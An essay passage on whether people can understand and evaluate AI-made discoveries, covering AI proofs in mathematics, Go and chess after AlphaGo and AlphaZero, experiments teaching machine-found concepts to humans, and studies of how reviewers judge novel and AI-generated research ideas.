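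William Thurston, a Fields medallist known for his work in geometry, argued that the aim of mathematics is understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes the 1994 essay in which Thurston compares counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes and writes, "What we are producing is human understanding." Collas calls theorems and proofs the *residue* of mathematical work and understanding its *product*. Each reader has to build the understanding again, even with a copy of the proof. Collas allows that AI systems may learn to choose good definitions as well as prove theorems, but says that someone would still have to recognise a good choice as good, which is also the sceptic's point about discovery loops.

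*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao and Maynard. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study and simplify until it reached the textbooks. They say AI companies now solve these problems directly, often in a rush and without a proper account of the ideas or the earlier work behind them, so a solution is no longer a reliable sign of insight. The signatories fear that fast production of "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground", but they accept that AI could also speed up genuine understanding.

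More than 7,200 people had signed within five days. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but was still dissatisfied. Doğan points out that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing it.

### What happens after a result appears

If understanding is the aim, we should look for evidence of it in what people do with a result. Chuma and colleagues report Tao's observation that a solved problem normally leads to talks, workshops and collaborations and draws newcomers into the field, but that AI-solved problems often have the opposite effect. The people who prompted the system can't answer questions about the result, and researchers keep promising directions to themselves for fear that someone with a better model will get there first. The New Indian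 Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao comparing this kind of work to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

Chuma and colleagues call such results "rootless". A rootless result is public, and others can check it, but no record lets a person follow the route to it, and nobody yet understands intuitively why it works well enough to extend or teach it. Following a route, in their sense, means being able to repeat each step, change one and see what happens, and apply the method to another problem. It also requires knowing which alternatives the searcher dropped, and why. A formal proof records only the steps that were kept, so a person may be unable to follow it even if a program can verify every line.

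The main example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A typical polynomial map of its degree, seven, has 360 coefficients to choose, and 1,329 terms of the Jacobian determinant have to vanish. When Alpöge posted the formula, nobody could see why those terms vanished. Tao called it a "massive miracle" when presented that way. Even after he worked out an explanation, he noted that one part still lacked a satisfying geometric reason.

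The same example also shows that a result can grow roots quickly. Within a week there were tens of follow-up papers, many written with AI help, and van den Essen eventually rebuilt the formula by hand. Chuma and colleagues accept that rootlessness is temporary and ends when somebody understands the result. Tao's observation is an expert's impression, without counts of workshops or new students to support it. It is also not quite about follow-up papers, which could multiply while fewer people learn the subject.

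People can also produce proofs that others find hard to understand. Thurston recalled that after he proved a classification theorem for foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, researchers left the field within a couple of years. He had written down only the key points, and newcomers struggled to learn the rest. But Thurston understood his proofs, so students could at least have asked him to explain them.

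### Whether to release a proof nobody understands

The Riemann proof forced mathematicians to decide within days whether a checked result that nobody understands is knowledge. Kevin Buzzard's four questions concern only whether Lean code proves what it is supposed to prove. The Riemann proof passed all four even though nobody knew what it contained.

Several specialists thought a checked proof that nobody understood was not good enough. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics, like the rest of science, aims to answer the question "why?", and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Alpöge had tried, but the result was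 more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Brian Conrad of Stanford University told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, whose rival 900-page draft, written without AI, became public the same day. But many mathematicians with no such connection also believe that authors should understand the proofs they release. An author who understands a proof can answer questions about it and take responsibility for it.

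The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), disagreed with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. Calegari also tells students that understanding is the goal, but asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Calegari argues that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that proof and understanding are now "two quite different things". Daniel Litt had compared mathematics in the age of AI to Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that contains every possible book. Calegari adds that Alpöge has taken the volume with the proof off the shelf, and concludes that "the work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to read it.

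A reader complained that the image of Borges's library made Alpöge sound passive. Calegari agreed and admitted not knowing how to judge the achievement. The image also leaves out how hard the search is, since nearly every book in the library is nonsense.

Conrad and Calegari both want mathematicians to understand the proof, and they disagree mainly about professional conduct. Calegari has the better case if making the code public helps mathematicians understand the proof sooner. The shorter versions and expositions of late November are evidence that it does, since they depended on the release. Conrad's norm could still be right as a general rule, because number theorists dropped other work for the Riemann hypothesis but will not do so for each of hundreds of unexplained theorems.

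### When results need to be used

Outside mathematics, it is harder to separate having good reason to accept a result from understanding it. People can know where a theorem holds without understanding it, but Adrian Thompson could not tell from his circuit's success whether it would work on a second chip. Understanding how something works is often what justifies trusting it in untested conditions.

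Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, worries in Asimov Press that AI systems may express discoveries in concepts that don't map onto ours, or in forms that suit other AI systems better than people. Carter calls this a "legibility problem", which is separate from whether anyone can see inside the systems. The discoveries may go unused, because a laboratory or a drug regulator has to interpret a finding before acting on it. The risk grows if AI systems form their own research communities, with conventions that change faster than people can follow.

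Like lithium, the diabetes drug metformin works, though nobody fully knows how. Carter points out that people reached it through a long chain of experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI-made discoveries may have no such history. But that history mostly gave people justification for believing that metformin works. A drug that an AI system proposed could go through the same trials, and doctors would then be as justified in prescribing it as they are in prescribing metformin.

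The legibility problem is more serious when people cannot say what to test. Carter proposes a "translation layer" of systems that specialise in explaining discoveries to people. Its users would be like Davidson's listeners, who had only the Saturnian's word for what the Plutonian said. This matters little in mathematics, because a readable version that is itself a valid proof explains why the theorem is true, whether or not it matches the machine's argument. Lamzouri's proof about the zeros of the zeta function was better because it did not follow Claude's. In biology or economics, a clear explanation of a machine's finding may be wrong about both the finding and the world, and someone would have to test it from scratch.

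### What this does to the sceptical claim

If knowledge needs only warrant, a discovery loop can give an evaluator knowledge that rests on an argument she could not have followed, let alone endorsed in advance. A sceptic can still reply that her knowledge is limited to what she can state. Suppose a system proves a theorem about objects whose definition runs to forty pages, and Lean accepts the proof. An evaluator who can't make sense of the definition knows that a string of symbols follows from the axioms, but doesn't know what the theorem is about. Warrant alone is therefore enough for unforeseen results and initially rejected ones, but not for concept-extending ones, because she can't believe a result without understanding at least what it claims.

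If knowledge requires understanding, the sceptic's case is much stronger, at least at first. On 20 November mathematicians had a checked proof of something they already believed, and they could not have explained it any better than the day before. By this standard the loop had not yet given them knowledge. But the sceptic claimed that a loop can never do so, and Lamzouri took only weeks to turn Claude's August paper into an argument that other specialists could refine. The sceptic might answer that whatever people come to understand must have been within their reach all along. Rey defended Fodor in the same way, and Carey's reply that nobody had denied this applies here too.

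How far people can understand a machine's ideas is an empirical question, and the evidence from Go is discouraging so far. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that its own network estimated a human expert would choose about 1 time in 10,000. The move is now known as Move 37. Ten years later, according to a report that Chuma and colleagues cite, professionals train by copying AI moves as closely as they can, and a professor of Go says that even the best of them have not yet worked out the principles behind those moves.

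## Experiments that teach people concepts found by machines

Go professionals who copy a program's moves without knowing the reasons for them may or may not be learning its ideas. To find out, researchers have compared professional games from before and after superhuman programs appeared. They have also run experiments in which people study a machine's solutions and then try to solve new problems alone.

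### Move 37

In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when tradition favoured the third and fourth lines. One commentator on the English-language broadcast first thought the move was a mistake. Others soon admired it, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes AlphaGo's play as an apparent violation of long-standing Go traditions.

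Any professional could have stated the claim that AlphaGo's move was good, but most would probably have denied it, so it was an initially rejected result. AlphaGo's win in that game is weak evidence that the move was good, since a strong player can win despite a bad move. The program's record over many games is much better evidence that its judgement was sound. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that he said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

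A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat the version that had defeated Ke by 89 games to 11. So the program that had corrected the professionals was still far from perfect play, and anyone who had adopted all its judgements would have adopted some mistakes.

### Go after AlphaGo

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and rated the player's decision higher when the gap was smaller. Decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

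Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also studied how professionals responded to a Go program. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, they found that move quality was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years at a gain of two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

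The improvement could still have another cause, despite its timing. The review also describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues on Korean professionals who were serving in the army without access to the new programs. The soldiers did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have limited their practice in other ways, but the comparison makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

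It is less clear what the players learned. A professional who memorises the replies a program recommends will score well when a similar program grades the moves. Such a reply also counts as novel if no professional has played it before. The studies are therefore strong evidence that access to the programs improved play, but weak evidence that players acquired new concepts.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on opening moves. The variety of openings has recently declined. But Beheim measured only the first two moves of each game, which leave little room for new ideas.

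In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at whole games instead. They used a strong program to estimate who would own each point on the board at the end, then placed stones at random and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They used these links to calculate how "tense" a position was, meaning how much the outcome in one area depended on the others.

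Tension in professional games was steady from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The rise brought professionals closer to the programs, but it began eight years before AlphaGo's match. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with earlier, weaker programs such as Crazy Stone. There were other changes in those years, including the spread of online play. Tension is not in itself a sign of skill, because beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. Professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate, while strong programs seem to keep their error rates low throughout.

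### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

A more direct test is to extract a concept from a machine and teach it to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

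They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with a task, with everything irrelevant removed. They search for concepts in the network's *activations*, the numbers each layer computes when the network processes a position. They represent each concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each of the layer's activations, z, by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, which should be high when the concept is present. The method will miss any concept that a weighted sum cannot capture.

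Nobody could label the positions that contained an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. If it prefers a line because of some idea, the score for that idea should be higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one. For each pair of lines they therefore solved this problem:

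minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small sets most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. The problem is *convex*, meaning that any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a computer can find it reliably.

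For example, suppose a layer has three numbers. At the first step, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line gives (3, 1, 1). At the second step, they give (2, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 4). Weights of zero would work if the preferred line only had to score at least as high as the rejected line, so suppose it must score at least 1 point more at each step. The differences between the lines are (−1, 4, 0) and (0, 2, −1), so the weights must satisfy −v₁ + 4v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, ½, 0). The concept is therefore whatever the second number represents, since the other two have zero weight.

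The real problems were much larger, since one of the layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers. To rule out more accidental solutions, they also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off a few moves later. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They discarded pairs of lines that AlphaZero had rated about equally, because the choice between them was arbitrary.

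To choose which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each layer. They chose layer 19, where AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, and layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, where the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. They used positions from AlphaZero's games where the program disagreed with an earlier version 75 rating points weaker, a gap that gives the stronger side about 61 per cent of the points in a match. Any idea that explains such a disagreement is one that AlphaZero picked up late in its training.

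### Filters for teachability and novelty

This procedure produces many lists of weights, and most are useless. Some stand for familiar chess ideas, and others fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues first kept the lists that another network could learn from examples.

For each candidate concept, the researchers collected *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored at least as high on the concept as a rejected line at every step. They split these at random into a training set and a test set. The student was the latest snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on the training set, then counted how often the two agreed on the test set.

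A stronger teacher might improve a student whatever the lesson, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. The teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

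The novelty filter compared how well two sets of building blocks could reproduce a concept's weights. One set came from the activations for AlphaZero's games and the other from those for human games. The score was

(error using the human blocks) − (error using AlphaZero's blocks),

where each error is the squared distance between the concept and the closest combination of the blocks. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's blocks did better however many blocks they allowed, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

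A high novelty score is only indirect evidence that people lack a concept, because the score depends on how AlphaZero's network represents the games people have played. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it, or might consider it and prefer something else. The weights also came from AlphaZero's positions, which may have biased the comparison towards AlphaZero's building blocks.

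### Four grandmasters

The chess players tested were among the best in the world. A blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though Schut and colleagues do not reveal who gave which answers. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts and attempted four puzzles for each concept in every phase.

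In the first phase, the players proposed moves for the puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
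|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which is right if the puzzle missing from the last phase counts as a failure.) Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

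In one puzzle, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural move towards the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen, worth nine points by the usual reckoning, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

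In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to give up a pawn in front of its own king. The player called the idea "useful" but "not natural". The player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. Comments on other puzzles included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

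### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and the gain they found is less certain than their standard error implies. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. But eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles must be fairly spread out. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, and the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The gain is probably real, but another small study could easily find a much smaller one.

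Even if the players' gain was real, it may not have come from learning the concepts. By the third phase they had seen a dozen or more solutions in which the natural move was wrong, so they may have just looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that elite players already search routinely for unobvious ideas. Their reply is reasonable, but a player who scored 0 out of 12 had good reason to change approach. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty.

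The researchers did not have a control group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then take the same final test, although they ran this control on the student networks. Student networks trained on one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, so part of what they learned was general. The same could be true of people.

The players may also have learned a different concept from the one in the network. They had four worked examples of each concept, mixed with examples of others. From the two puzzles above, a player might conclude that it helps to provoke a weakness before attacking, or that a queen is worth less than people think. Either lesson could help with the next puzzle without matching the concept in the network's weights. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and concede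 that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common.

The blog post argues that the grandmasters may not have lacked a concept at all. It suggests that strong players often know the relevant idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. AlphaZero calculates better, so it can tell when the idea works. This plausibly explains the first-phase scores, but it explains the improvement less well, since studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player calculate better. If the gain is real, the players probably changed which moves they thought worth calculating.

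Schut and colleagues similarly speculate that people have fixed expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, the players learned to weight old concepts differently, much as the psychologists in the Centaur study improved their formula by weighting two familiar considerations.

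Whether a new weighting can count as a new concept depends on the standard. Fodor and Carey would probably disagree, and Cao and Yang's test is more informative here. The grandmasters may have met half of it, since they solved more puzzles with presumably the same power of calculation. The other half depends on the length of the concept's definition, which nobody has written. For now, the grandmasters' new moves are best classed as initially rejected results, since the players had mostly passed over such moves before the lessons.

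Some independent evidence suggests that strong chess networks organise positions differently from people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues adapted the method to a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested whether six textbook ideas, such as control of the centre, could be detected in its activations. In the early layers, their best method detected the ideas with about 80 to 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50 to 65 per cent, not far above guessing.

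Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", but unfamiliar representations don't necessarily reflect a better understanding of chess. The same network plays far worse when the pieces start in shuffled positions, although the principles of chess still apply, so some of what it stores is probably memorised patterns. The deep layers may also just discard information they don't need for choosing a move.

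### A strategy handed down

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran an experiment with a control group, which the chess study lacked. They paid 1,155 people to play a game on small networks of nodes joined by links. Players made ten moves, and each link added or subtracted points. Players could reach the best links, worth 400 points each, only by first taking at least three links that subtracted 50 points each. A player who took these losses early could earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points, while one who always took the largest immediate gain could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000. Players saw only the links leading from their current node, so they couldn't see that early losses would lead to larger gains.

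The participants formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, programs trained on the game took three of the eight places in the first generation. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Every network was new, so copying a particular sequence of moves would not help.

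Among the 600 players in the all-human groups, one discovered the winning strategy and four others learned it from that player. In the groups that began with machines, 90 per cent of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. In 9 of these 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine. In the other six, at least one person learned the strategy, but it later died out. The average advantage of the groups that began with machines over the all-human groups shrank from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last.

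Players also had to write down their strategy, but these notes were not passed on. Depending on the generation, 30 to 50 per cent of players in the machine groups mentioned accepting losses on purpose, compared with almost nobody in the other groups. The people who coded the notes did not know which group each came from. Many participants had therefore worked out the idea from watching moves and could put it into words, which is better evidence of understanding than a correct answer to a chess puzzle.

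The idea was simple, though. Anyone can understand "take a loss now for a bigger gain later", so the machines showed people an unforeseen result but taught them no new concept. The machines also practiced on 1,000 networks and each person on only six, and people with as much practice might well have found the strategy. In pilot versions, participants discovered simpler strategies without help and could not learn or pass on ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that machines change what people do only when a strategy is hard to find but fairly easy to teach. In a simulation, the machines' advantage also disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer.

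Both experiments used ideas that the researchers had reason to think were teachable. The results are evidence that people can learn some machine discoveries, but we can't infer from them what share of a system's useful ideas people could learn.

### Why games are a favourable case

The rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody's ideas about good play can bias the result, even if professionals disapprove of a move such as a stone on the fifth line. A program can also play millions of games against itself, which gives it evidence about differences too small for a person to notice in a lifetime. Because ratings come from results, researchers can tell which people are the best evaluators and whether the machine is better than they are.

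However, the test only works if somebody runs it. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move in a popular opening. According to Beheim, the move had a respectable record of wins, but professionals soon stopped playing it. Professionals may now defer to programs in the same way. The programs are better guides, but deferring to them teaches players no more about why a move is good than deferring to Go Seigen did.

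Even the chess study graded grandmasters by whether their answers matched AlphaZero's, rather than by whether their moves won. A different move of nearly equal strength therefore counted as wrong, and a player could gain points by learning to predict which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. Researchers could have tested the moves by having a strong program play on from each answer, but this would not have tested anyone's reasons for choosing them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now explain their actions in English and expresses the hope that this will help people learn faster, but a win is no evidence that such an explanation is the true one.

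People may learn little from a superhuman scientific system even when they can check its answers. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and biologists can check its predictions against measured structures. But Brinkmann and colleagues note that AlphaFold, unlike AlphaGo, had not yet given people new intuitions.

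## How well people judge unfamiliar ideas

In Go, the rules determine whether a strange move was good. Most evaluators have no such rules when they first see an idea, and must decide whether it deserves money, time or belief before anyone has tested it. They may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar, or accept a bad one because it sounds right.

### Grant reviewers and novel proposals

Reviewers who score grant proposals decide whether to endorse research before it is done. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, describes an experiment on such reviewers at a leading medical school. The school invited ideas for research on diseases of the hormone system and received 150 short proposals, each by a single scientist. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as reviewers. About a third had published on these diseases,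 a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to the subject. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than those whose work was farthest from it. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, the closeness itself probably caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults.

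To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject headings, about 12 on average. Twelve headings make 66 pairs, and a proposal's novelty depended on the share of its pairs that no paper in PubMed, the main database of medical research, had ever combined. In a straight-line fit, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel, slightly more than the standard deviation of all the scores. But reviewers gave higher scores to more novel proposals up to a point, and only the most novel fifth did badly. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), estimated that one extra standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points.

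This part of the result is less secure, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, the ones for proposals from inside the university, where the researchers could adjust for the author's record. The most novel proposals may really have been worse. Boudreau and colleagues reply that riskier ideas should have divided the reviewers more, and did not. But they acknowledge that reviewers may be unable to tell which unfamiliar ideas could turn out brilliantly.

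Even at face value, the novelty penalty is too small to support the sceptic's case about discovery loops. Scores for the most novel proposals were as spread out as scores for the rest, so some reviewers presumably liked them. In the terms of the NOVA model, novelty lowered the probability of acceptance, but not to zero. Specialists gave lower scores to everything near their own field and were not especially hard on novel proposals.

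### Novel papers after publication

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed more than a million research articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher when the journals came from distant fields. Only 11 per cent of the articles did this. Wang and colleagues called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1 per cent of its field.

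Over 14 years, a highly novel article had 40 per cent higher odds of joining the most-cited 1 per cent in its field than a comparable article with no new combinations. That raises a chance of 1 in 100 to about 1.4 in 100, so nearly all highly novel articles still fell outside the top 1 per cent. In the first three years they were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they gained an advantage only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain one. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with impact factors 18 per cent lower, and their extra citations came mostly from other fields.

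An article may be cited slowly because readers hadn't seen it or needed time to build on it, rather than because they rejected it. Citing a new pair of journals is also a rough sign of a new idea, since a paper could cite two journals that had never been cited together without containing anything surprising, and a paper that overturns a field could cite the usual ones.

Later studies only partly confirm the earlier findings. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including rejected manuscripts, which studies of published papers miss. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32 per cent. They favoured conventional manuscripts even more, by 19.9 points. A manuscript could be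 both novel and conventional, because the study measured novelty by its most unusual combinations of references and conventionality by its typical ones. Editors apparently favour unusual ideas most when the rest of the manuscript is conventional.

Journals miss some of the best work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked manuscripts sent to three elite medical journals and concluded that editors and reviewers generally chose well. But the journals rejected the 14 manuscripts that later became the most cited, and editors turned down 12 of those without sending them for review.

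Evidence on funding is mixed too. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant periods at the US National Institutes of Health. On four measures of risk, such as moving away from one's earlier work, the agency renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. But it renewed novel research more often. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, found that applicants to the European Research Council, which exists to fund risky pioneering work, were less likely to win grants if they had a record of highly novel research, even among those with excellent publications. Unsuccessful applicants then reduced their highly novel research.

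Evaluators may penalise unfamiliar ideas mainly when they have only their existing framework to judge them by. This would explain most of these findings, though the studies measure novelty in ways too different to prove it. A finished manuscript contains results that a doubtful reader can check, and a renewal application follows years of results, but a first proposal offers only a plan. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a similar theory, in which novel work does well when researchers can show sceptics the evidence.

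### Ideas proposed by AI

Reviewers can also be too generous before there is evidence for an idea. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, describes a blind comparison of research proposals on seven topics in language processing, involving 104 researchers. Reviewers rated the AI-generated proposals as more novel than those by people. The comparison wasn't quite even, since each person contributed one idea while the AI system generated many and kept the best.

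Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from that study, 19 from people and 24 from an AI system, without telling them the source. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
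|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than people's ideas on every measure when judged on paper, but lower on every measure once the projects were finished. With 43 projects, the final gap is too small to be sure of, but the larger fall in scores for AI ideas is well established. Reviewers' scores for an idea on paper mostly had little relation to the finished project's scores.

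The AI system was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than today's, so a newer one might keep more of its lead. The finding about the judges is more likely to hold for newer models. The system had generated thousands of candidates per topic and compared them in a tournament, which favoured whatever looked best on the page. Thompson's search exploited accidental features of his chip in much the same way. An evaluator who reads the tournament's winners sees the ideas most likely to appeal to her, whether or not they are good.

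*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) reports a far larger survey, which invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI ideas derived from their own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably right than whether it was new. Social scientists tolerated risk better than life scientists did. Favouring familiar ideas may be sensible, since an idea close to a successful paper has a good chance of working. But the organisers also trained a model on the ratings until it was about as consistent with them as human peer reviewers are. Using that model to choose ideas automatically would build the scientists' preference for the familiar into the discovery process.

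### Judges that share the generator's tastes

AI judges can rate ideas differently from people. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, asked 35 teams of students to write one-page research proposals and revise them a week later, which produced 70 documents. Some teams worked with AI and the others without it. Human reviewers saw no real difference, scoring the AI-assisted proposals 3.45 out of 5 overall and the others 3.41. The language model GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 3.94 and the others 3.76. It differed most from the human reviewers on how widely the proposals would apply, rating the AI-assisted ones higher while the human reviewers slightly preferred the others.

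Chen and colleagues tested four AI judges but report this comparison only for GPT-4.1, which had agreed best with people overall. The evidence is fairly thin. Across all the ratings, the difference between GPT-4.1's preference and the human one could arise by chance about 6 times in 100, and the calculation overstates how much data there is by treating a proposal and its revision as separate cases. The result is a reason for caution about loops in which AI both proposes and judges ideas, but a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

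In the same experiment, GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the human average than a typical human reviewer's were, missing by 0.48 points against 0.57, but it was worse at putting proposals in the same order. A small error can therefore be a misleading test of an AI judge, since a judge who gave every proposal the average mark would rarely miss by much but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on 1,381 research ideas. Language models gave reasons much like the experts' but reached different verdicts on novelty, so a reader convinced by the reasons could easily accept the wrong verdict.

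### Copying that reviewers missed

A proposal may look novel because its readers don't know the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts judged 18 to be copied outright or largely assembled from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent of the 50 documents. Two of the 12 were among four proposals that the organisers of the earlier blind comparison had published as examples of their system's work.

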